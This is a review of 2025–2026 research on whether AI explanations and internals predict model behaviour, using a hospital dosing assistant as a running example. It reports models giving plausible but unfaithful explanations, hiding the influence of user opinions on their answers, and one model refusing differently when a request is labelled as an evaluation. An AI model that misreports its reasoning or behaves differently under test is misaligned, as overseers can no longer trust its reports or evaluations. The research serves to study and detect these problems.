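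The gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus her accuracy without it. Suppose a nurse predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 76 with them. The gain is 6 percentage points. She started with 30 errors and now has 24, so the explanations removed a fifth of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this fraction the normalised simulatability gain:

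(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without) = 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20

A pharmacist who goes from 95 correct predictions to 96 gains only one point but makes a fifth fewer errors. Both measures can be negative. If the explanations misled the nurse and she got only 67 right, her gain would be −3 points and her normalised gain −0.10.

The first phase matters because observers can often predict an answer without any explanation. A tester who measured only the 76% would credit the explanations with 70 answers that the nurse could already predict.

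### People become more confident but hardly more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the two-phase test with 28 people. The participants saw yes/no questions that tested general knowledge and reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", together with GPT-4's answers. There were seven sets of altered questions. Three language models each wrote one set, and the other four came from controlled changes to the original questions, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

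The participants predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference is 14 predictions out of 700 (100 for each method), which could well be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If nurses reacted the same way, explanations would make them much more willing to rely on predictions that were barely more accurate.

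The participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the altered question. But an explanation could distract participants with a convincing detail. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from this that it would judge police officers to be in danger, which turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

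Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers, and explanations raised their scores much more than people's. The weaker model gained about 31 points on average and the stronger one about 15. Part of this gain may come from the test's design, which let the models decline to guess when the evidence seemed too thin. On questions with an added fact, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than chance. Explanations may therefore have raised its score partly by making it guess more often.

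Language models are also poor substitutes for people in this test. On the questions that people answered, the model observer made the same yes/no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Most of the results below come from model observers, so they may not hold for nurses.

### Which explanations help

A model can explain an answer by writing out its reasoning step by step beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by justifying the answer afterwards. A separate program can also explain the answer through feature attribution, which means altering parts of the input, measuring how much the output changes, and reporting which parts affected it most.

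In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared these forms on 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage, and some questions could not be answered from it. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini tried to predict their answers word for word.

| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions, in percentage points |
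|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Most influential words | −1 to 1 |

A single word such as "1263" probably gives the observer too little information about how the model read the passage. Having another language model rewrite the selected evidence as a more fluent sentence did not help much either, adding only about 2 points.

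Chains of thought help an observer mostly by explaining the passage, so the large gain from them doesn't show that they reveal how a particular model works. When Hong and Roth gave the observer Llama's reasoning, predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24 points. The same reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. So about three quarters of the gain came from information that was useful for predicting any of the models, such as a remark that the passage never mentions a certain office.

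Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much wider test of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The altered case in each pair was normally another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two characteristics, such as age. Five language models, several of them among the 18, served as observers.

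Explanations helped observers predict the answers of every model, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%. But observers did almost as well with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. For Claude 4.5, it was 30.2% and 28.0%.

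Mayne and colleagues see the remaining difference as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. The difference appeared in all five model families, so it is probably real but small. Most of the gain came from having a sensible account of the case, whoever wrote it.

Some explanations misled every observer, which the averages don't show. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

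### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Conversations are messier than records of patients or employees, where a model can explain its judgement by listing a few characteristics. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in response to real users' requests and then searched for its causes.

A user asked for an explanation of a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down, and adds its second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 model gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The mistake came from the names "max" and "min". When an investigating program, itself run by a language model, renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

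Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and turned them into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and they left out everything in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from an edit that the investigating program had selected as worth testing.

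They then asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own odd behaviour. Five observers, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims with and without these explanations. The explanations gave no improvement for either model. (Three tools that read a model's internal activations did not help observers either.)

Next, Karvonen and colleagues trained the Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. The trained models learned to name specific causes and to describe edits that would test them. Their explanations helped the weaker observers, but the stronger ones did worse than they had without any explanation. The explanations were confident and detailed but often wrong. Following them did little harm to weak observers, whose own predictions were poorer, but strong observers sometimes gave up a better prediction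 of their own.

Yes/no questions worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to say whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was from reading the conversation. In a separate test, a Qwen model and a Llama model were each trained on data about itself and on data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the improved accuracy does not show that the models had learned to examine their own internal workings.

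### Training models to explain themselves

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model during training when its written reasoning lets an observer predict its answers to altered questions. In their main test, they add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the altered question omits it. The reasoning should attribute the model's answer to the cue if the cue changed that answer, and not otherwise.

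Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rarely mentioned that a cue had influenced its answer. In one example, a woman had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user said they thought this was acceptable. The model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut would normally be unacceptable but it would adjust its response to match the user's view. Its answer still followed the user's opinion, but an observer could now see this and predict the answer it would have given without that opinion.

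On one set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that an observer could detect rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Hase and Potts combine detection and false alarms into a single score that an observer cannot raise by always or never blaming the cue. This score typically rose by about 35 points.

The results were much weaker when a language model wrote the altered questions and varied them more, for example by asking about "least" instead of "most". The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, though this is ordinary accuracy and so not on the same scale as the earlier figure. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better explanations. Hase and Potts also found that training on planted cues did not help with the varied questions, nor did training on the varied questions help with planted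 cues.

Even a small change in the kind of cue could limit how much training helped. Training one Qwen model with cues in favour of an answer raised its score on such cues from 34% to 72%, but its score on cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%. A hospital that trained its assistant to admit being swayed by a doctor's suggestion therefore could not assume that the assistant would also admit being swayed by a doctor's warning.

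A model's stated policy could cover many questions at once. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately record how it responds. A panel of language-model judges scores whether the two agree. Training can then change either the description or the behaviour to match the other.

Pres and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew the true answers. A model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For many coins, it could imitate the flips but could not state the bias. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own flips, without telling it the true values. After this training, it reported the biases much more accurately, including those of ten coins that the training had left out.

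They then trained a small Llama model to describe when it would refuse requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the descriptions. Before training, the descriptions made Gemini's predictions slightly worse (a normalised gain of −0.09). After training had adjusted the descriptions to fit the model's behaviour, the descriptions removed about four fifths of the prediction errors (a gain of 0.81). In another test, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to the model's description. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.

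Training the behaviour instead made the model safer but no easier to predict. The share of harmful responses to a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalised gain was −0.29, probably because the descriptions remained vague. When Pres and colleagues trained the behaviour and the descriptions together, the gain was 0.66 and the share of harmful responses was 3.5%.

The gain of 0.81 is by far the best result in these studies, but it covers only whether the model will refuse. Achieving it took some care, because the training tended to produce statements such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour and predict very little. The method worked less well on a Qwen model that seldom refused, because there were almost no refusals for the description to fit. Pres and colleagues did not test requests designed to trick the model, and they expect the method to miss rare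 behaviour. If the assistant gives an unsafe dose once in 100,000 answers, its description of its own dosing policy will probably not mention it.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how well the observers predict without help, since good predictors have little room to improve. Normalising the gain accounts for this, but a strong observer may also have already worked out most of what the explanation contains. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.81 on claims about Gemma just by reading the conversations. To help such an observer, an explanation would have to contain something that a careful reader would miss. Limited room to improve cannot explain why strong observers got worse, which must have happened because they believed explanations that were wrong.

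The choice of altered questions probably matters more. Suppose a model gives the same answer to the altered question as to the original 90% of the time. An observer who always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time, so an explanation can add at most 10 percentage points. If the tester instead picks questions so that half of the same model's answers change, that observer will be right only half of the time, and a good explanation could add up to 50 points.

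The studies tested observers on very different tasks. Mayne and colleagues changed one or two characteristics that an explanation would naturally mention. Hase and Potts kept only those varied questions on which the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer could not predict the model's answer by working out its own. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that was surprising, in conversations with many possible causes. They suggest that this difference may explain why their results were less favourable than those of Mayne and colleagues. Even within the January study by Hong and Roth, people's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the question had changed.

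Some of the remaining errors come from the model's own randomness. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an observer would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For one Qwen model, this observer's normalised gain would be 78%, because the model sometimes gives a less likely answer. With the model's explanations, the gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can also vary from run to run, so a single run cannot show whether they are faithful.

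An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it sounds right but does not match the process that produced the answer. In a simple case found by Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked a Qwen model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader would have had no reason to doubt the model's explanation, and would have wrongly predicted from it that the order made no difference.

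An explanation can improve an observer's predictions without describing the model's process. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from a different model, which had no access to the first model's process, improved predictions nearly as much as the model's own explanations did. It is therefore safer to treat the gain as a measure of how useful an explanation is to a particular observer on a particular set of questions, although Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. To test whether an explanation contains anything specific to the model, we have to compare it with one from another model that gave the same answer.

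If the hospital already has an altered question in mind, it can predict the answer by running the question 30 times and counting the answers, so it doesn't need an explanation for that. An explanation could be more useful for suggesting a cause nobody had thought of. If the assistant's explanation for lowering a dose is the patient's liver disease, a pharmacist can remove that detail from the question, run it again, and see whether the dose changes.

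## Can a model's internals reveal what it will do on new kinds of input?

The hospital can find out how the assistant handles an altered question by running it thirty times, but it can't run questions that nobody has thought of. Tests on patients of 70 to 80 kg also can't show whether the assistant has learned to give everyone 1,000 mg or to dose by weight. But if these two rules leave different traces in the network while it answers questions about adults, an engineer could use those traces to predict the dose it would give a one-year-old. In two studies from 2025, researchers made predictions of this kind with some success, on small models or simple tasks. The studies differ on whether the traces have to be part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

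### Two rules that agree in training

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created the same ambiguity with strings of brackets. They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to accept or reject each string. A model could learn either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`, but only the counting rule accepts `())(`.

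| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Opened minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. But the nesting rule rejects it at the third symbol, which closes a bracket that was never opened.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so no model saw a string like `())(` in training. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two kinds. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A model that counts brackets accepts all of these strings, while one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

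The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and different levels of weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. For each combination of settings, Li and colleagues trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, changing just one of these two random factors made a difference of more than 90 percentage points in the share of new strings rejected.

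In all, 66 models accepted every new string, and 61 of those had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the new strings, but only three rejected all of them.

Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule on new strings, instead accepting any string that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. They can't have been doing this on familiar strings, because they would have wrongly accepted about half of the bad ones. Their near-perfect scores on familiar strings therefore gave no sign of this behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early in training, and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 18 models were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network.

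Li and colleagues drew a map that places models close together if they gave similar answers to the new strings. The models clustered around the rules, which the researchers take as support for earlier claims that following a rule is categorical. A model may therefore follow either one rule or another, even though our understanding of it comes in degrees. This would help the hospital, because a few questions about children would reveal which dosing rule the assistant follows, and the hospital could use that rule to predict the remaining answers.

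However, not all the models fall clearly into these clusters. By the end of training, only 53% of them accepted at least 80% of the new strings or rejected at least 80% of them. Three-layer models varied especially widely. Some models therefore seem to have learned a clear rule, while others behave like a mixture of rules, and a few test questions would be much less useful for predicting what those models will do.

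### Reading the rule from attention

At each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to one and determine how much each position contributes to the information the head passes on. The bracket models output their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head used there.

Li and colleagues were looking for heads that respond to violations, which are positions where the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. The only violation in `())(` is the third symbol. A head would be tracking violations if it gave that symbol a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, or if it gave that symbol almost no weight and spread its attention over the others. They called a head hierarchical if it separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the familiar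 strings that contained both. Familiar strings such as `())` contain violations too, so the researchers could identify these heads without any new strings.

A model doesn't need to track violations to follow the counting rule, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model follows the nesting rule. Li and colleagues checked this on the 180 models with two or three layers, counting a model as nesting if it rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the models with at least one hierarchical head, 96% were nesting models. Only 68% of the nesting models had such a head, and the rest had apparently learned the rule without a detectable one.

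For models not used to fit the predictor, predictions based on the heads had an AUROC of 0.85. Predictions based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay did better, with an AUROC of 0.95. But when the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the models used to fit the predictor, these three settings did little better than guessing (0.54), while the heads still reached 0.73.

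Li and colleagues also gave a standard statistical program five general measures of attention, such as how far along the string it was centred. The program had no definition of a violation, yet it scored 0.88 on random models and 0.75 on unseen settings, slightly better than the heads. The human interpretation made the prediction easier to understand but no more accurate.

The researchers repeated the test with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Each has about 19 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as the bracket models. The 79 models differ essentially only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. A typical training example turns "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the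 main clause. Both rules work on every training sentence, but they give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

The predictor here was whether a model had an attention head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those preferred the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models preferred that rule, so always predicting it would be right for 67% of them. Predicting from the heads would be right for about 72%, only slightly more. One reason may be that the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every familiar sentence, so a head that merely finds the first auxiliary would show the same attention pattern on those sentences.

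### A sign of the rule that works against it

The evidence described so far is observational, because it comes from watching the networks run. Causal evidence requires changing something inside a network and measuring the effect, usually by ablation, which means disabling a part. Li and colleagues did this by forcing every attention head to spread its weight evenly over all the positions it could attend to. The network still ran, but its heads could no longer pick out violations.

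The result depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head gives more weight to violations if the string ends on one, and to the other positions if it doesn't. Both types focus on the third symbol of the familiar string `())`, which ends on a violation. But `())(` doesn't end on a violation, so a sign-matching head focuses on the other three symbols. Most models with hierarchical heads had only the sign-matching type.

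Ablating heads that detected violations in the new strings made models reject fewer of those strings, as we would expect if the heads helped to carry out the nesting rule. Ablating heads that behaved as sign-matching heads on the new strings made models reject more. Both types of head were good signs that a model followed the nesting rule, even though the sign-matching heads hindered it from doing so.

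Li and colleagues do not know why the sign-matching heads exist. The heads might be a side effect of learning to nest, or they might malfunction on new strings. The reversal also depends on how the heads are sorted. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce rejections. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. An engineer who had seen only familiar strings could therefore have predicted the rule, but not that some of these heads would work against it.

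Ablating attention patterns on familiar strings was also a poor guide to what ablating them would do on new ones. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed the results on new strings a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks have backup parts that make up for the damage on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

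In the question-forming models, some heads were a modest sign that a model followed the rule, but they didn't visibly help or hinder it in doing so. Disabling them left accuracy perfect on familiar sentences and changed it by less than one percentage point on average on new ones.

### Predicting whether one answer will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, defend the opposite approach, which looks for the parts of a network that produce its answers. They wanted to predict whether a single answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be correct after an irrelevant change to the question.

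In one task used by Huang and colleagues, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. A plausible account is that it checks the price against each limit separately. Researchers can test this account by running the model on two questions and copying some of its activations from one run into the other. Suppose the limits are $3 and $8, and the item costs $5 in one question and $9 in the other. If certain activations hold the result of the upper check, copying them from the $9 run into the $5 run should change the answer from yes to no. Huang and colleagues call activations that pass such tests causal features.

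Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses these transplants to make predictions. Another task tells the model that Anna and Ben were working in a shop and that Anna gave a book to someone, and asks for the name that appears only once. The causal feature records whether that name came first or second. For the new questions, Huang and colleagues used the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese. The method works as follows:

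1. Run the model on the new question, say about Li Bai and Du Fu, where the right answer is Du Fu, the second name.
2. Copy the activations that should record "second".
3. Insert them into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly, such as one about Carl and Dora.
4. Count how often the model now gives the second name, Dora.

If it nearly always does, the model has probably also computed the position correctly in the new question, so its answer is likely to be right. If the familiar runs give a mixture of Carl and Dora, the model's answer to the new question is probably wrong.

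Value probing takes less computation because it needs no transplants. A simple classifier learns from familiar questions to read "first" or "second" from the causal feature. On a new question, a confident reading, such as 98% for "second", suggests that the model will answer correctly, and an uncertain one, such as 55%, suggests that it will answer incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and with an ordinary probe. The probe is a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the question, regardless of what those activations do in the model. Here are the AUROCs for the best variant of each method on five of the ten changes they tested.

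| Change to the question | Model's own probability | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, after unusual examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with an added option "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
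| Longer passages from Harry Potter, which the model must not identify | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes. The price task shows that a good score on familiar questions can be misleading. With dollar signs, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. With a different currency sign, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation's to 0.86.

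The choice of causal features accounts for some of this advantage, but much of it comes from the transplants. Huang and colleagues also trained the ordinary kind of probe on the causal features, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Averaged over the ten changes, that probe scores 0.78 on the causal features and 0.71 at the end of the question. Value probing also uses the causal features, but it averages only 0.75. A feature can also have a strong effect on the answer and still predict little about whether the answer is correct, because the model may compute the feature easily in either case.

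The method needs a good account of how the model does the task. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers only had an account of how the model picks an option. On the familiar version of those questions, the model's own probability (0.81) predicted slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.79). The method scored highest on the task with names, where a few lines of ordinary code could work out the right answer without looking inside the model.

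### Where the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model will follow, so each model is a single case. They can use anything that tends to arise in the same training runs as the rule, even a useless by-product. Huang and colleagues predict which questions one model will answer correctly. A permanent trait of the model can't help them, because it is the same for every question. They need something that differs between the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and the steps that lead to the answer are a natural place to look.

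Researchers still disagree about whether features a model does not use can reliably predict its behaviour. Huang and colleagues conclude that they cannot. The sign-matching heads do not contradict this outright, since they do affect the answer, though in the unexpected direction. The question-forming models are a better counterexample, but still a weak one. Their heads predicted behaviour only a little better than a constant guess, and although disabling them made no visible difference, Li and colleagues warn that this is poor evidence that a part is unused, since a backup may have taken over.

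Neither study used the other's method. Transplanting activations between bracket strings would show more precisely than ablation what the sign-matching heads contribute. Another useful experiment would test whether simply observing Llama's attention predicts its errors as well as the transplants do.

### The true mechanism or a useful description

Li and colleagues connect their results to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the things in a good theory, such as quarks, really exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists hold that the aim of science is to predict what we observe, and that a theory can do this without being literally true. Some instrumentalists deny that beliefs and desires are real but accept that talking about them helps predict what people do. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They are satisfied if the idea of nested structure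 predicts a network's answers, whether or not any particular head implements the nesting rule.

One argument for finding the true mechanism is that we would then know how to change the model. If an engineer wants a bracket model to count instead of nest, and disables the sign-matching heads because they are associated with nesting, she could make the model reject even more of the new strings. A reliable prediction is enough for a hospital that only has to decide whether its assistant may answer questions about children, but a developer who has to correct the assistant's dosing rule needs to know what causes the rule.

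Realists can also argue that a correlation lasts only as long as its cause. The training settings predicted the rule very well among similar models but failed on an unseen combination. The attention heads held up better, but a new way of training could also break their correlation with the nesting rule, and an engineer who didn't know the reason for the correlation would have no warning.

Instrumentalists can reply that causal findings also often fail to carry over, as the correlation of 0.24 shows. Intervening can also disturb what is being studied. Li and colleagues give an example from genetics, where cutting DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR can activate a gene that suppresses tumours. Cells in which that gene's response is defective then survive better, so researchers may unknowingly study unusual cells. Geneticists have also learned a lot from correlations, such as a link between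 red hair and sensitivity to pain.

One can be a realist about the rule while treating the heads only as instruments for prediction. Whether a bracket model nests is a fact about its behaviour that anyone can check with 1,000 strings. Li and colleagues claim to have predicted that fact, but they don't claim that the heads they used are how the model nests.

### A competition on mathematical reasoning

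*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies and proposes a public competition on a similar question. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must say whether the model's success is robust, meaning it would survive changes to the problem, or spurious. They may use the model's weights, activations and token probabilities. One track includes the best models of any size, and the other is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The organisers planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December and hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December.

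The Fields Model Initiative's public announcement, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, poses the question of which AI "truly understands the problem" and which is "faking it". The labels depend only on behaviour, although the question sounds like a realist's. A success counts as robust if no type of rewriting lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as spurious if some type lowers it by at least 25, with cases in between left unlabelled.

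Before the competition, Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that even the 58% overstates the probe's accuracy, because it comes from picking the best layer after seeing the results. The average over all layers was 50.1%.

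Ishraq and colleagues entered both tracks and published their results in November. They had noticed that whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels matched. Robustness therefore seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model, so they predicted it from the problem's difficulty. They trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to estimate, from a model's activations as it processes a problem, how long a reference model would reason about it. They predicted that a success was robust if the estimate was short.

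On the hidden test cases, this method was right on 10 of 14 in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same answer for each model would have been right on 9 and 12, only one and two fewer. On 34 labelled cases the organisers had released, the method was right on 28, compared with 18 for constant answers and 24 for a method that used only the length of the problem text. But Ishraq and colleagues had used these same cases to decide that easy problems should count as robust.

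The relation reversed on another set of mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.88 on the organisers' cases and 0.35 on the other set, where easy problems were more often spurious. This is probably because different rewrites determined the labels in each set. In the olympiad problems, the rewrite that most often mattered added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the correct answer was that no solution exists. One model did not identify the contradiction in any of its 274 attempts at such problems. In the other set, the decisive rewrite moved the problem to a different domain, and easy problems received this rewrite more often. "Robust" therefore meant different things in the two sets, and a predictor that had learned one meaning did worse than chance on the other.

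Ishraq and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information their probe reads. They pushed a Qwen model's activations in the direction the probe associates with long reasoning. The probe's readings in later layers changed, but the model reasoned for just as long as before. They pushed at only one layer and one strength, so a larger change might have had an effect.

### How far this reaches on large models

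The bracket models have at most 153,000 parameters, about a ten-millionth as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Huang and colleagues tested changed questions only on models of about 8 billion parameters. They tried counterfactual simulation on a 13-billion-parameter model, but only on familiar questions about cities, where it scored 0.88 and the model's own probability scored 0.65. They skipped it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computing. The largest model in the AIMO entry, gpt-oss-120b, did not fit in the available memory, so Ishraq and colleagues used constant answers for it without examining its internals.

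Larger models contain predictive signals. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe could detect reasoning errors in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.95, and it reached 0.79 at the first step of reasoning, before any mistake appeared in the text. Four attempts to correct the errors by intervening on the same signal failed. When the researchers transplanted activations from correct reasoning into faulty reasoning, the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. The signal can warn of errors in an answer already under way, but it doesn't predict how the model will respond to inputs it hasn't yet received.

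Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder on large models, where a single attention head matters less and nobody knows in advance which rules to look for. The approach also needs a population of models. The hospital has only one assistant, and it would need dozens of similar ones whose dosing for children it had already checked. Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, but it requires a tested account of the steps that model takes to work out a dose.

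## Does behaviour in one context carry over to another?

Without a tested account of how the assistant works out a dose, the hospital has to judge it by its behaviour and hope that it will act the same way on the wards as it does in tests. In 2026 several research groups tested whether behaviour carries over like this by changing one feature of a model's context and keeping the rest the same. Behaviour often changed, sometimes in opposite directions for different models. But models also differ in ways that show up across many situations, and some training has improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples.

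### The same request, labelled as a test

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how much models' answers change when a request looks like a test. They wrote 20 requests in two wordings each and paired every wording with three openings. The openings described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. Each model answered the 120 prompts seven times, giving 840 answers per model. Another language model, which did not see the openings, sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and other kinds.

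Olmo 3 Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, refused 59% of the requests labelled as an evaluation, 55% of those labelled as live and 48% of the standalone ones. It gave harmful help in 3.6% of its answers under the evaluation label and 7.1% under the live label. The other four models refused less often under the evaluation label than under the live one, in three cases by 9 to 20 percentage points.

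The difference in Olmo came from its later training. Its base version, which had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, refused about 11 points less often under the evaluation label than under the live one. Later training raised refusals by 34 points under the evaluation label and by 19 under the live label. The evaluation label may resemble the prompts Olmo learned to refuse, so the difference needn't involve any intention to deceive. Burnat and Davidson claim only to measure a change in behaviour.

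Twenty requests is a small sample, and one of them produced 29 of Olmo's 48 harmful answers. The results also depend on which classifier judges the answers. A second classifier looked for unsafe material in an answer, whether or not the answer helped with the harmful task. Under that classifier, Olmo's pattern remained, but most of the differences between model families disappeared.

### Language and surrounding software

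An instruction that makes a system safer in English may have no effect in another language, or may make the system less safe. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran 1,584 simulations of interacting language-model agents. The first 150 used groups of ten agents and varied how many had instructions to behave in an aligned way. Fukui scored each group on an index of collective pathology, which covers behaviour such as suppressing dissent. Having more agents with these instructions lowered the index by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by about 0.8 in Japanese.

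In a further 1,174 simulations across 16 languages, the instructions reduced the index in eight languages and had no effect or made things worse in the other eight. Fukui's conclusion that safety validated in English does not transfer to other languages seems too strong, since it did transfer to some of them. When Fukui compared three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. A hospital would therefore have to test its own model in each language its nurses use.

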